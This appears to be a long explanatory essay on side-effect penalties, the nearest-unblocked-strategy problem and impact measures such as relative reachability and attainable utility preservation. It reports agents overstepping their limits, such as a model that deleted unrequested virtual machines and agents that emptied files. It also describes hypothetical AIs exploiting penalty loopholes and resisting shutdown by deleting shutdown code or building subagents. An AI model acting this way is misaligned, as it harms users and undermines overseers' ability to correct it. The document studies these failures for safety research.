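# Does patching a side-effect penalty only move the optimizer to the next loophole?

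## How side-effect penalties work and what a loophole in one is

A side-effect penalty reduces an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world beyond what its task needs. Designers usually apply it in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and comes to favour the actions that earn more. An impact measure, a formula that turns a change in the world into a number, determines the size of the penalty. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an early statement of the problem, listing negative side effects among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning.

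Sometimes a penalty fails to rule out a harmful plan. Designers can then patch the penalty by changing its formula to exclude that plan, and the agent chooses again from the plans that remain. Some researchers expect the patching never to end, some think a correct definition of impact would end it, and some think a penalty can be useful even if it still has loopholes.

### Why a task reward is not enough

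Amodei and colleagues imagined a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the shortest path, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward does not depend on the vase. The designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list every disruption in advance. They argue that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment leaves the agent indifferent to all the others, so it may do a lot of damage for a very small gain on its task. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) similarly says that it is hard to penalize the many bad things that could happen while an agent makes a widget, even though rewarding it for making the widget may be easy.

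In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans split the reward into two parts. The first covers the task, and it tends to be roughly right because the designer built the agent for that task and has thought about it. The second covers how the agent should treat everything else, and to write it the designer would have to anticipate whatever can go wrong outside the task. A penalty on change is a coarse substitute for this second part. The rationale is that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large arbitrary change is more likely to spoil something than to improve it.

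Current AI agents can complete a task and still cause harm along the way. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave four coding agents 150 programming tasks, each with one hidden test for success and another for a particular harm. In one task, the user wanted a script that would add the contents of one file to another, without adding them again if it ran twice. An agent met the requirement by emptying the source file, which the user hadn't asked it to change. On average, the agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm. The benchmark's builders searched for small wording changes that led weaker agents to cause harm and kept the cases where this worked, so the 37% is not a rate for everyday work.

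The rates are lower for office tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, and 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal also included a change the user had not authorized. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first. On the unambiguous tasks, the rate was 4.1%. These tasks also contain deliberate traps, so the results are better evidence of whether the problem exists than of how often ordinary users meet it.

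OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from real use. A user inside the company authorized the model to delete three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The model could not find them, picked three others without asking, and killed the processes running on them. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost. OpenAI described the overall rate of such behaviour as low. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the later model is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions.

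Developers already train against some side effects they can name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes training sessions in which a simulated user kept making edits that conflicted with the model's work, and the model earned reward for not undoing them. In *RLVP* (2026), a penalty on destructive actions that a program can check for reduced those actions by a factor of six compared with training on outcomes alone, and the trained model issued more productive commands than before. Rewards and penalties like these work when designers can say beforehand which actions they want to prevent. A general side-effect penalty is meant to cover the side effects that designers didn't list.

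### The formula and its three choices

Most proposals share one form:

score = task reward − λ × measured impact

Lindner and colleagues write the measured impact as d(s, b), the deviation of the actual world state s from a comparison state b. The penalty weight λ is zero or larger. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) use the same form in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, with β in place of λ. Designers choose the comparison state, the way of measuring distance from it, and the weight.

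The baseline is the state that the penalty compares against. Suppose an agent has pumped water off a field for nine days, and rain has fallen during that time. The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent was switched on, so on day 10 the penalty compares the current field with the field before any pumping or rain. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the start, which here is the field as the rain alone would have left it. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would follow if the agent did nothing at this one step, given everything it did earlier. On day 10, the penalty compares the result of running the pump that day with the result of leaving it off.

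Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, connect each baseline with an assumption about what makes the world suit people's purposes: the state of things at the start, the processes under way at the start, or processes that keep readjusting in response to the agent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the side-effects literature uses the baseline to measure impact, not to judge how well the agent performs. An agent that exactly matches its inaction baseline has no measured impact, but it has usually done nothing useful.

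The penalty also needs a way to measure change. Amodei and colleagues noted that the obvious measure, a distance between two descriptions of the world, depends heavily on how the world is described. For example, a spinning fan may count as a constant environment or as one that never stops changing. Later measures track how much harder other states have become to reach (relative reachability), or how much the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals has changed (attainable utility preservation, or AUP).

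To use any such measure before acting, the agent also needs a forecast. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, therefore list the agent's model of the world as a separate component, alongside the baseline and the measure. Almost any action has large effects in the very long run, for instance through the weather, so they argue that a penalty should count only effects the agent can to some extent predict.

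The weight sets how much task reward the agent will give up to avoid a unit of measured impact. In Krakovna and colleagues' two examples, an agent walking from one point to another can save a little time by breaking a vase in its way, and an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. The right weight makes the penalty larger than the small gain from breaking the vase but smaller than the large gain from making the omelette. They prefer a penalty to a hard constraint because a ban on irreversible changes would rule out both.

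Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how wrong the specified reward might be. If λ is too small, the agent still causes side effects, and if it is too large, the agent can't do its job. Designers commonly start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the agent can then go straight from doing nothing to doing harm, because the range of useful values may be narrower than the step between the values tried.

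A side-effect penalty can reduce helpful behaviour as well as harm. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports an experiment in which language-model agents on different teams could do each other favours. Penalising favours that harmed an absent team cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1% in the cases built as traps. The agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and the success rate of those who had asked fell by the same amount.

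### Loopholes and the nearest unblocked strategy

The true impact of a plan is the number the designers would assign to it if they could inspect all its consequences. The agent receives only the measured impact. A loophole is a plan whose measured impact is far below its true impact.

Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that controls a chemical plant and earns reward for output, minus a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Several reactions make the product. The one with the best ratio of output to waste may release a small amount of something toxic, while another releases a larger amount of something harmless, such as oxygen. The penalty then favours the toxic reaction. Changing λ does not fix this, because a high value makes the system shut the plant down and a lower one leaves the risk of toxic waste. The designers have to patch the penalty by changing what it counts.

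The nearest unblocked strategy is the top-scoring plan after a patch. The phrase comes from *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. The article describes the process in rounds. In round i, the agent has preferences Uᵢ, and the best plan it can carry out, Xᵢ, is unacceptable to people. They add a penalty term Pᵢ to exclude it, which produces new preferences Uᵢ₊₁. The agent's behaviour may look fine for a while. Then its plan set (all the plans it can think of and carry out) grows, and the new best plan, Xᵢ₊₁, turns out to be very similar to Xᵢ, with the smallest change that keeps it outside Pᵢ.

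In the article's example, an AI whose goal is human happiness plans to give people heroin. Its programmers penalize heroin and then other drugs, and the AI turns to drugs that are not on the list. When they penalize the whole category, it plans to build a separate machine to do the job. After a patch for machines, it plans to pay people to do it, and after a patch for that, to run an advertising campaign so that people choose to take heroin themselves. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a more everyday example with a cleaning robot. After a patch against breaking white vases, the robot breaks a blue one, and after a patch against breaking blue vases, it breaks one of another colour.

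The plan most similar to the old one (the "nearest") is often also the one with the highest reward (the "top-scoring"), because similar plans are likely to share whatever made the old plan score well. But the two can differ, and the definition doesn't require the next plan to be harmful.

This repeated sequence of loophole, patch and next loophole is the patch cycle. Turner and colleagues similarly treat reward specification as a repeated game in which designers supply a reward function, the agent optimizes it, and the designers correct it. They add that a correction is of little use once the agent has done something irreversible. In Arbital's story, the programmers catch each early plan before the AI carries it out, and the example below assumes the same.

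### A worked example: the flooded field

An agent must dry a flooded field, and its designers calculate the reward on day 30. It considers five plans. An ordinary pump dries part of the field and disturbs little. The other four plans all end with the river in a new course, which dries the field almost completely but does great damage downstream. The penalty weight λ is 1. Without the agent, the river would have stayed in its original course, so the penalty is the same whether the baseline is the starting state or inaction. The penalty therefore depends on which changes the formula counts.

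The first patch adds a simple penalty that counts only the changes the agent makes by day 1. The second extends the measurement to day 30 but exempts what other agents do, so that this agent isn't penalized for other people's decisions. The third removes the exemption for people the agent has influenced, and the fourth removes it for machines the agent has built. The pump's measured impact is 1 under every version. The measured impact of each other plan is 9 if the version covers that plan and 0 if it doesn't. These figures ignore small preliminaries, such as a crack in a dam. The last five columns give the agent's score for each plan, with its choice in bold.

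| Plan | Reward | True impact | No penalty | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: run an ordinary pump | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | **5** |
| B: divert the river now | 10 | 9 | **10** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C: weaken a dam so that it diverts the river later | 9.8 | 9 | 9.8 | **9.8** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| D: persuade an engineer to order the diversion | 9.6 | 9 | 9.6 | 9.6 | **9.6** | 0.6 | 0.6 |
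| E: build a machine that diverts the river | 9.4 | 9 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 | **9.4** | 0.4 |

With no penalty, the agent diverts the river at once. Patch 1 lowers that plan's score to 1, so the agent weakens the dam instead, because the river is then still in its bed on day 1. After patch 2 it talks to the engineer, and after patch 3 it builds the machine. It runs the pump, for a score of 5, only after patch 4.

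True impact stays at 9 for four rounds, while the reward falls by 0.2 a round. Each of the first three patches does what its designers wrote it to do, but leaves them slightly worse off. Reward minus true impact falls from 1 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 before it rises to 5. The designers would also have trouble seeing this from the penalty's readings, because measured impact is 0 in the three rounds when the agent exploits a loophole and 1 in the round when it behaves well.

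Increasing the weight λ would not have helped, because after patch 1 the dam plan has a measured impact of 0. It scores 9.8 at any value of λ, while the pump's score of 6 − λ falls as λ rises. The weight would matter if the formula penalized every plan for its true impact. The pump would then beat the immediate diversion for any λ above 0.5 and standing idle (a score of 0) for any λ below 6.

Nor does the measure have to be exact. A harmful plan beats the pump only if its measured impact is less than

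1 + (its reward − 6) / λ

which for the dam plan at λ = 1 comes to 4.8. A formula that registered 5 of the 9 units of damage would therefore have been enough to make the agent prefer the pump to the dam. At λ = 2 the threshold drops to 2.9. So a loophole that hides part of a plan's impact may yield to a heavier weight, and a loophole that hides all of it will not.

The cycle ends after four patches because the table has five rows. If there were a sixth plan, with a reward of 9.2, that moved the river by some route patch 4 does not cover, the agent would choose it instead of the pump. Designers who had started with the fourth version of the penalty, however, would have got the pump at the first attempt. The question about patching is whether the plan sets of real agents resemble this table, with a few bad rows above a good one, or keep gaining new rows as the agents become more capable.

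## The case that each patch moves the optimizer to the next loophole

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wrote much of Arbital, expects harmful plans to keep appearing in real plan sets. He thinks a penalty that excludes one harmful plan usually leaves another that earns reward in almost the same way, and that a more capable agent will find it.

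In Arbital's heroin example, the AI goes back to harmless work after the patch against advertising campaigns, and its programmers see nothing wrong. It becomes more capable until they can no longer edit it against its will. It then finds that it can alter people's brains so that they produce extreme levels of their own opiates. So a single loophole is enough to defeat patching if it comes within the agent's reach after the designers have lost the ability to patch.

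### Three preconditions

Arbital lists three conditions under which designers should expect the next loophole to be close to the last one.

- **The agent searches for plans by their consequences.** If it chose a plan because the plan leads to some goal, a similar plan may lead there too.
- **The domain is too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours of a bad plan.** A ban on heroin leaves a great many other chemicals and tricks with nearly the same effect.
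- **The designers have no exact specification of what they value.** They can recognize many bad outcomes, but they can't write down a test that picks out all of them.

Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet the richness condition. Suppose a program has a penalty for playing in the centre. The board has only nine squares, so the designers can confirm that the patch is complete by checking that none of the other eight does the same job as the centre.

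Chess is far too rich for that kind of check, but it fails the condition about values. A chess program has an exact test for which final positions are wins, so nobody has to keep patching the definition of winning. Arbital complicates this with a hypothetical early, weak chess program that kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some odd reason. If its programmers banned the move, it might well move the queen to the left edge instead. An exact goal is of limited use while the program's estimate of a good move is poor. Chess programmers can keep improving that estimate because they can use checkmate to judge whether they have succeeded, but designers of an impact measure have no equivalent test.

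By the same reasoning, designers might finish patching a penalty in a small simulated world and learn little about how well it would work in a large one.

Arbital also compares the optimizer to businesses, which often respond when a government outlaws a profitable practice by moving to a neighbouring one that barely satisfies the letter of the law. Arbital grants that law-abiding people are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms. In the comments under *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, one reader cites a closer case, Douglas Lenat's strategy-discovering program Eurisko. After rule changes in a naval wargame, Eurisko several times found a strategy close to the one the changes had taken away.

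### Two sources of patch resistance

Arbital's *Patch resistance* defines a problem as patch-resistant if most simple solutions would just make it reappear elsewhere. The article attributes this to two causes.

One reason to expect new loopholes is pressure from instrumental goals, which help with almost any task. Staying switched on is an example. Suppose designers write a shutdown function into an AI, and the AI deletes the code because it can achieve more while running. When they penalize deletion, it writes another function that restarts it after each shutdown. When they penalize running after a shutdown, it builds a subagent to carry on the work while it is off.

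The other is the complexity of what people value. Designers who want an AI to make people happy might start by rewarding smiles, and the AI proposes to hold people's lips in place with metal pins. If they reward the brain states that usually produce smiles instead, the AI goes back to proposing heroin and its substitutes. If they then require that happiness come from real events, it proposes to put everyone in a simulated world. Each correction specifies a little more of what people mean by happiness but leaves the rest unspecified.

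These two sources predict different patterns of failure. Instrumental pressure should produce loopholes that all serve the same purpose, even in agents with quite different tasks. Designers could then guess the purpose of the next loophole, if not its form, and the remedy would be to remove the advantage the agent gains from such loopholes instead of banning them one at a time. Complexity of value should produce loopholes that serve many purposes and vary with the task. These would be harder to guess, but they should become rarer as the agent receives more information about what people want.

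Escaping a side-effect penalty raises an agent's score whatever its task is, so the agent always has an instrumental reason to do it. Which changes in the world matter also depends on people's values, unless designers can find a measure that avoids that question.

Arbital compares patching with AI researchers' past attempts to represent everyday reasoning in formal logic. For example, an alarm suggests a burglar, unless there has been an earthquake, which can also set off alarms. The rules kept needing more special cases. Causal models later handled such cases compactly by representing the burglar and the earthquake as separate causes of the alarm. Yudkowsky uses the episode to warn against patching with the wrong tools, but it also shows that a long run of failed patches can end when somebody finds the right representation.

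### From the cauldron to the impact measure

*Edge instantiation* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes an agent whose task is to fill a cauldron. Its score rises with the amount of water, so it floods the workplace. The designers then forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material in total. The agent moves less than 50 kilograms to build subagents, which build further agents, and the workplace floods again.

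The 50-kilogram limit is a crude impact measure. It counts the mass that the agent moves itself, which is a fair guide to the damage as long as the agent works alone. (More refined measures have their own trouble with subagents, which a later section covers.)

Suppose the designers also remove the reward for extra water, so that the agent scores 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. The agent might still raise its probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building subagents that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong. That adds 0.0009 to its expected score, and because no penalty offsets this gain, the agent would prefer this plan even if it causes a flood.

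A side-effect penalty works well against this particular plan. The agent will give up the subagents once λ times their measured impact exceeds 0.0009, so even a very insensitive measure would work if it detects the subagents' work at all.

Yudkowsky also claims that the more a perfect impact measure would hold an agent back, the more the agent gains from a leak in an imperfect one. In the flooded field from the previous section, the agent's best option under a perfect measure is the pump, which scores 5. Weakening the dam scores 9.8 when the penalty misses it, so the agent gains 4.8 from the leak. If the pump had a reward of 9.5 instead of 6, it would score 8.5, and the agent would gain only 1.3 from the same leak. Designers can therefore reduce the incentive to exploit leaks without changing the penalty, by giving the agent better acceptable ways to do its job.

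The pressure toward loopholes comes from picking the plan with the highest score, even if the agent isn't hostile to the penalty. A plan can score highest by having a high reward or by having an impact that the formula underestimates. A measure might therefore be accurate on a random sample of plans and still be wrong about the one the agent picks.

### What growing capability changes

A more capable agent can think of more plans, and any of the new ones may be a loophole. It also has a better model of cause and effect, which can change the measured impact of plans it already knew about.

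Suppose an impact measure counts how many things an action affects. An agent with a crude model of the world believes that running a pump affects a field, a ditch and a fuel tank. An agent with a very good model knows that every action slightly influences everything that happens later. All its plans then receive the maximum penalty, so the penalty can't change which plan ranks highest.

Suppose every plan for the flooded field now has a measured impact of 100, and only doing nothing has an impact of 0. At λ = 1 the agent does nothing, since even diverting the river immediately scores 10 − 100 = −90. Its designers then lower λ to make it useful. Just below λ = 0.1, diverting the river scores slightly more than 0, while the pump scores about −4, so the agent goes straight from doing nothing to the most destructive plan. Lindner and colleagues warned that the range of useful weights might be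 narrow, but when the penalty is saturated, as it is here, no value of λ makes the agent choose the pump.

Measuring the size of effects instead of counting them doesn't necessarily help. Weather is chaotic, so a butterfly's wingbeat may decide whether there is a hurricane a year later. If the measure sums how far every air molecule ends up from where it would otherwise have been, almost anything the agent does will rearrange the atmosphere, so causing a hurricane on purpose adds nothing to the penalty.

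One possible patch, similar to Naiff and Goel's proposal, is to count only effects that the agent can foresee. The penalty would then cover a hurricane the agent causes deliberately, but not one that a small action sets off unforeseeably. Yudkowsky worries that this patch might also let an agent release a poison as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt. That could happen if the penalty is based on predictable changes to particular people, but not if it is based on the expected number of victims.

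While the agent's model is crude, the penalty works and the designers see good behaviour. The penalty saturates only when the model improves, possibly after the AI has become too capable to shut down. Yudkowsky gives another example with the same timing, a proposed penalty that was a fraction whose denominator could come close to zero in some imaginable worlds. An agent able to imagine those worlds would have spent all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of an enormous penalty.

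Arbital concludes from such cases that anything designers had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably break at a much higher one. The weather example supports this for measures that count physical changes. It is weaker evidence about measures of what an agent can achieve, since displaced air molecules seldom make much difference to that.

### When the next plan is similar, and when it is harmful

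Yudkowsky's argument shows less than the heroin example suggests. The agent will, by definition, take the best remaining plan, but it doesn't follow that this plan will resemble the old one or do any harm.

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong gives a reason to expect the optimizer's next plan to resemble the one that was blocked. Behaviours close to a high-scoring one probably score high too. This holds only if reward changes gradually between similar plans and no very different plan scores higher. If the flooded-field example had included a pump that earned 9.9 with no measured impact, the first patch would have been enough, because the dam plan scores only 9.8.

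Harm needs a separate argument, because two almost identical plans can differ in whether they cause it. A robot that passes a few centimetres further from the vase takes nearly the same path but leaves the vase intact, and breaking the vase never added to its reward. In the flooded field, moving the river is what dries the land, so any plan that moves it gets nearly the full reward and does nearly the full damage. Patching should therefore end quickly where the harm is a by-product that can be avoided with little loss of reward, and slowly where the reward and the harm have the same cause.

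*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical version of this distinction. In its model, people value L attributes of the world, but a robot's objective includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. Limited resources force trade-offs among the attributes. The paper proves that if the optimization converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value, because reducing it frees resources for the attributes in the objective. How much people lose depends partly on how low the missing attributes can go. The vase and the robot's path don't compete for shared resources in this way, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a robot to seek out vases to break.

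Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask how accurate an objective has to be. One of their models has a finite number of world states, each of which people value at somewhere between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the agent's values differ from people's on at most a fraction β of the states. Assume that people regard some states as better than others and none as perfect. Then the training standard can let through a catastrophic objective, one that leads to the worst state under unlimited optimization, exactly when

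β ≥ 1 / (number of states)

which means as soon as a single state can have the wrong value. They illustrate this with a railway junction that has four possible settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The last setting makes two trains crash. An agent that agrees about the other three and values the crash at 1 will cause the crash.

The requirement loosens when people regard some states as perfect, because an error then has to spoil all of those states too. The theorem shows that a catastrophic objective exists among those that meet the standard, but not that training or a patch is likely to produce it.

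Yudkowsky concedes in *Edge instantiation* that an impact penalty won't exclude some strange, extreme ways of meeting a goal, because they don't have an extreme effect on the world. Many of these will fail to do the task properly, but without doing great damage.

Commenters under Armstrong's post also object that real patches are not as narrow as "don't break white vases". A child scolded for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that breaking blue ones is allowed, and engineers can write patches that are just as general. Another commenter adds that neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. The reply is that the simplest rule is sometimes the wrong one. If people give reward by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" explains the reward more simply than any rule about what those people want. Armstrong later commented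 that he no longer really agreed with the post, but he didn't say which parts he had in mind.

### Later versions of the argument

Recent versions mostly try to show that the preconditions will hold for the AI systems that people want to build.

Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, defend the condition about searching by consequences. They consider AI systems that could do scientific work on the scale of curing cancer. Nobody can predict the steps or obstacles in such work, so the system has to find new ways to reach an outcome as it goes. The same ability lets it get around what they call shallow constraints, which are easy to state but fail under optimization. For example, an agent banned from making false statements can still mislead people by choosing which true things to tell them. A deeper constraint would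 refer to the result, such as whether the listener's beliefs became less accurate. Barnett and Gillen call writing constraints that hold a problem of adversarial robustness, meaning that a constraint has to withstand a search for its weak points, but they don't think it is impossible.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, go further in *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that the thinking that solves hard technical problems also finds ways around a programmer's constraints, so developers can't easily train away the ability to evade constraints and keep the ability to solve problems. Soares has compared this with trying to stop an AI from noticing that the Earth is round. The AI will learn about shadows and trigonometry for other purposes, and can work out the Earth's shape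 from them. Whether a forbidden plan would work is also a fact about the world, and the AI may discover it by a route that nobody thought to block.

This reasoning is strongest against a constraint that leaves the agent's goal unchanged. A side-effect penalty changes the score, so a harmful plan that the penalty measures properly no longer scores well. The comparison with the round Earth applies to whatever the penalty fails to measure.

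Another page of the supplement, *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, describes MIRI's attempts to patch an agent's design on paper. MIRI wanted an agent that would pursue one objective until somebody pressed a button, then switch to another, without interfering with the button. An agent that cares only about its current objective will prevent the press. If the designers combine the two objectives into one, the agent will either press the button itself or prevent the press, depending on which objective is easier to satisfy. If they scale the objectives so that the agent expects the same score from both, it is indifferent to the button only until its first setback, and then it prefers to have the button pressed. Workshops with mathematicians produced no good solution.

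A September 2025 post, *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, traces much of MIRI's confidence to this record of failed fixes, and acknowledges that readers are right to be wary of unexplained confidence. The record is evidence that the obvious repairs fail, but it comes from a small group working on an idealized problem. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write that far more effort has gone into string theory.

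The argument also applies to constraints an AI learns in training. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann imagine an AI that has learned to value both honesty and making money. If its concept of honesty differs slightly from ours, and it can think of enough ways to make money, some of them will probably be honest by its standards and dishonest by ours.

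In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study how many bits of information about what designers want an agent's objective must contain to be safe. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes leads to catastrophe unless the objective contains an impractically large number of bits. They also note that most known cases of agents exploiting their objectives have been benign, and that designers could usually fix them by changing the objective. A patch adds bits to the objective. Excluding heroin adds very few, while a general definition of impact might add many more or make most of the required bits unnecessary.

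### Whether low impact has a simpler core

Arbital states that calling a problem patch-resistant is a warning against naive solutions and doesn't mean that the problem is unsolvable. Yudkowsky also hopes that "have fewer side effects" will turn out to be much simpler than "avoid bad effects", with a core that an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training. It could be simpler because "fewer", unlike "bad", might not depend on everything people care about.

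Some side effects are the point of the task. If an AI cures cancer, people will notice that they feel better, hospitals will lose income and the population will grow. Designers don't want the AI to prevent any of this. They might exempt all further consequences of a completed task from the penalty. But if the task is to paint cars pink and the AI uses microscopic machines that copy themselves, the exemption would also cover the machines' later spread through the neighbourhood. To allow the first kind of consequence and forbid the second, the penalty seems to need a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable changes, which brings back the complexity it was supposed to avoid.

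Arbital recommends that designers approve particular kinds of plan in advance instead of banning bad ones from an ever-growing set. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied on the site that a maximizer with ad hoc penalties looks so clearly doomed that people are unlikely to build one. Yudkowsky has said he would worry much less if a simple, easily trained concept covered everything an AI shouldn't do, still allowed it to do important work, and held up under strong optimization.

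## The case that a correct definition of impact ends the patching

Yudkowsky's hope that low impact has a simple core leads to a more optimistic view of patching. On this view, loopholes appear because designers measure a substitute for impact, such as kilograms moved or vases broken, and an agent can keep the substitute small while doing great damage. If designers measured impact itself, a more capable agent would still think of more plans, but no plan's measured impact would be far below its true impact.

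### The world with the AI switched off

Stuart Armstrong's early blog post *The mathematics of reduced impact* starts from the idea that if a very powerful AI pursues a goal without restraint, that goal is the most important fact anyone could know about the future. The goal would hardly matter if the AI had little impact, and the world would look much the same as if nobody had built it.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, turned this contrast into a formula. Their AI maximizes u − μR, where u is its task score, R is the penalty and μ is the penalty weight. They put an upper limit on u but none on R, so no task score can make up for an enormous impact. Their baseline is the world in which the AI never turned on. To give that world a real probability, they suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.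 X is the event that the signal arrives, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't.

Almost every particle will end up somewhere different in the two worlds, and the penalty has to ignore this. It should also ignore some differences that matter a great deal. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because of eating apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins a very close election. Armstrong and Levinstein would still call the breakfast low-impact, because all sorts of trifles could have swung that election. Their penalty therefore compares probabilities, and only for a chosen list of variables:

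R = the largest value, over all worlds w, of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

V_w lists the variables' values in world w, and P is the probability of those values given that the AI is on (X) or off (¬X). The variables might include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of variables, so that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of them.

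Commenters under Armstrong's post had already debated whether a measure like this would restrain an AI or provoke it. One imagined an AI whose answer to a question makes the reader sneeze, which happens to prevent a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The world is now far from its baseline, so the AI breaks out of its box and destroys Florida, imitating the hurricane as closely as it can. Another commenter replied that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs, and an AI that can't trace the effects of a sneeze expects much the same weather whether it answers or not. The AI can also always do nothing, so if its task score can't exceed 1, it will reject any plan with an expected penalty above 1. The designers therefore need a measure that reliably gives large interventions a penalty above 1.

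Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an AI in full control of the world could set every variable to any value, but they intend the measure to stop an AI before it gains that control. Using a billion variables makes a loophole much harder to find, since a plan has to satisfy all the constraints at once, but a list of variables still doesn't define impact.

The same paper sketches a version closer to later work. It replaces the variables with a large set of utility functions, which are rules for scoring outcomes, and penalizes the AI if turning it on changes the expected score under any of them. Later measures are based on how high the AI could raise each score if it tried.

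### Counting the states an agent can still reach

Krakovna and colleagues measure impact by the states of the world that the agent can no longer bring about, or can bring about only with more difficulty. They begin with how easily an agent can get from state x to state y:

reach(x, y) = the largest value of E[γ^N] over all policies

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y under that policy, and E is the expected value. The discount factor γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. Slow routes count for less when γ is below 1, and if γ equals 1, reach(x, y) is the agent's best chance of ever getting from x to y.

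One possible penalty is 1 − reach(s, b), which measures how hard it has become to get from the current state s back to the baseline state b. Any irreversible action raises this penalty to its maximum of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred at no further cost. Relative reachability takes all the other states into account:

d(s, b) = (1/n) × Σ max(reach(b, z) − reach(s, z), 0)

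The sum runs over every state z, and n is the number of states. Taking the maximum with 0 discards the states that have become easier to reach, so d is the average loss.

Suppose a room contains three vases, each intact or broken, so there are eight states. The agent can break vases but can't mend them, and γ is 1. At the start it can reach all eight states. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only four, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. If it breaks all three, it can reach only one, so the penalty is 7/8 = 0.875. The simpler penalty would be 1 in both cases.

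This is an improvement, but the formula doesn't penalize breaking vases the way people would. In a room with a hundred vases, the penalty is 0.5 for breaking the first and about 0.5 in total for breaking the other 99. Krakovna and colleagues say their measure avoids three known bad incentives, and accept that there may be others they haven't considered.

### Counting the goals an agent can still achieve

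Alex Turner introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP) in a 2018 blog post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*. On the AXRP podcast in 2021, he summed up its penalty as how much the agent changes its ability to achieve a range of other goals.

Turner and colleagues give the simplest version of the formula:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

score(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

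Here s is the current state, a is the action being considered, and ∅ is doing nothing for one step. R(s, a) is the task reward and λ is the penalty weight. The designers supply a set of auxiliary goals, numbered by i, and both sums run over that set. Qᵢ(s, a), the attainable utility of goal i, is the total discounted reward the agent could expect if it took action a and then did its best to achieve goal i. Dividing by the scale makes the penalty independent of the units in which the designers score the auxiliary goals.

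The flooded field can illustrate the calculation with invented numbers. In this example, each plan counts as a single action, and the designers choose three auxiliary goals.

| Auxiliary goal | Q after doing nothing | Q after running the pump | Q after diverting the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply water to the town downstream | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Grow wheat on the field | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Deliver goods by truck, using the same fuel | 8 | 7 | 6 |
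| Sum of absolute changes | 0 | 3 | 17 |

The scale is 10 + 2 + 8 = 20, so the scaled penalty is 3/20 = 0.15 for the pump and 17/20 = 0.85 for the diversion. With task rewards of 6 and 10 as before, and λ = 10, the pump scores 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 and the diversion scores 10 − 8.5 = 1.5. The agent runs the pump, as it would for any λ between about 5.7 and 40.

Two of the pump's three units of change come from making the field better for wheat, which is close to what the designers wanted. Relative reachability ignores such gains. Turner and colleagues penalize them, odd as that may seem, because people must be able to correct the agent. A factory robot that hides to avoid shutdown gains the ability to achieve many goals that it couldn't achieve once switched off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding.

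### Why large plans should show up

Turner had nearly concluded that impact had no simple core. Measures of "effects on the world" seemed to give an agent a reason either to stop other people from having effects or to get them to cause effects on its behalf. He came to think that measuring effects on the world was the mistake, and instead defined impact as "change to our ability to achieve goals."

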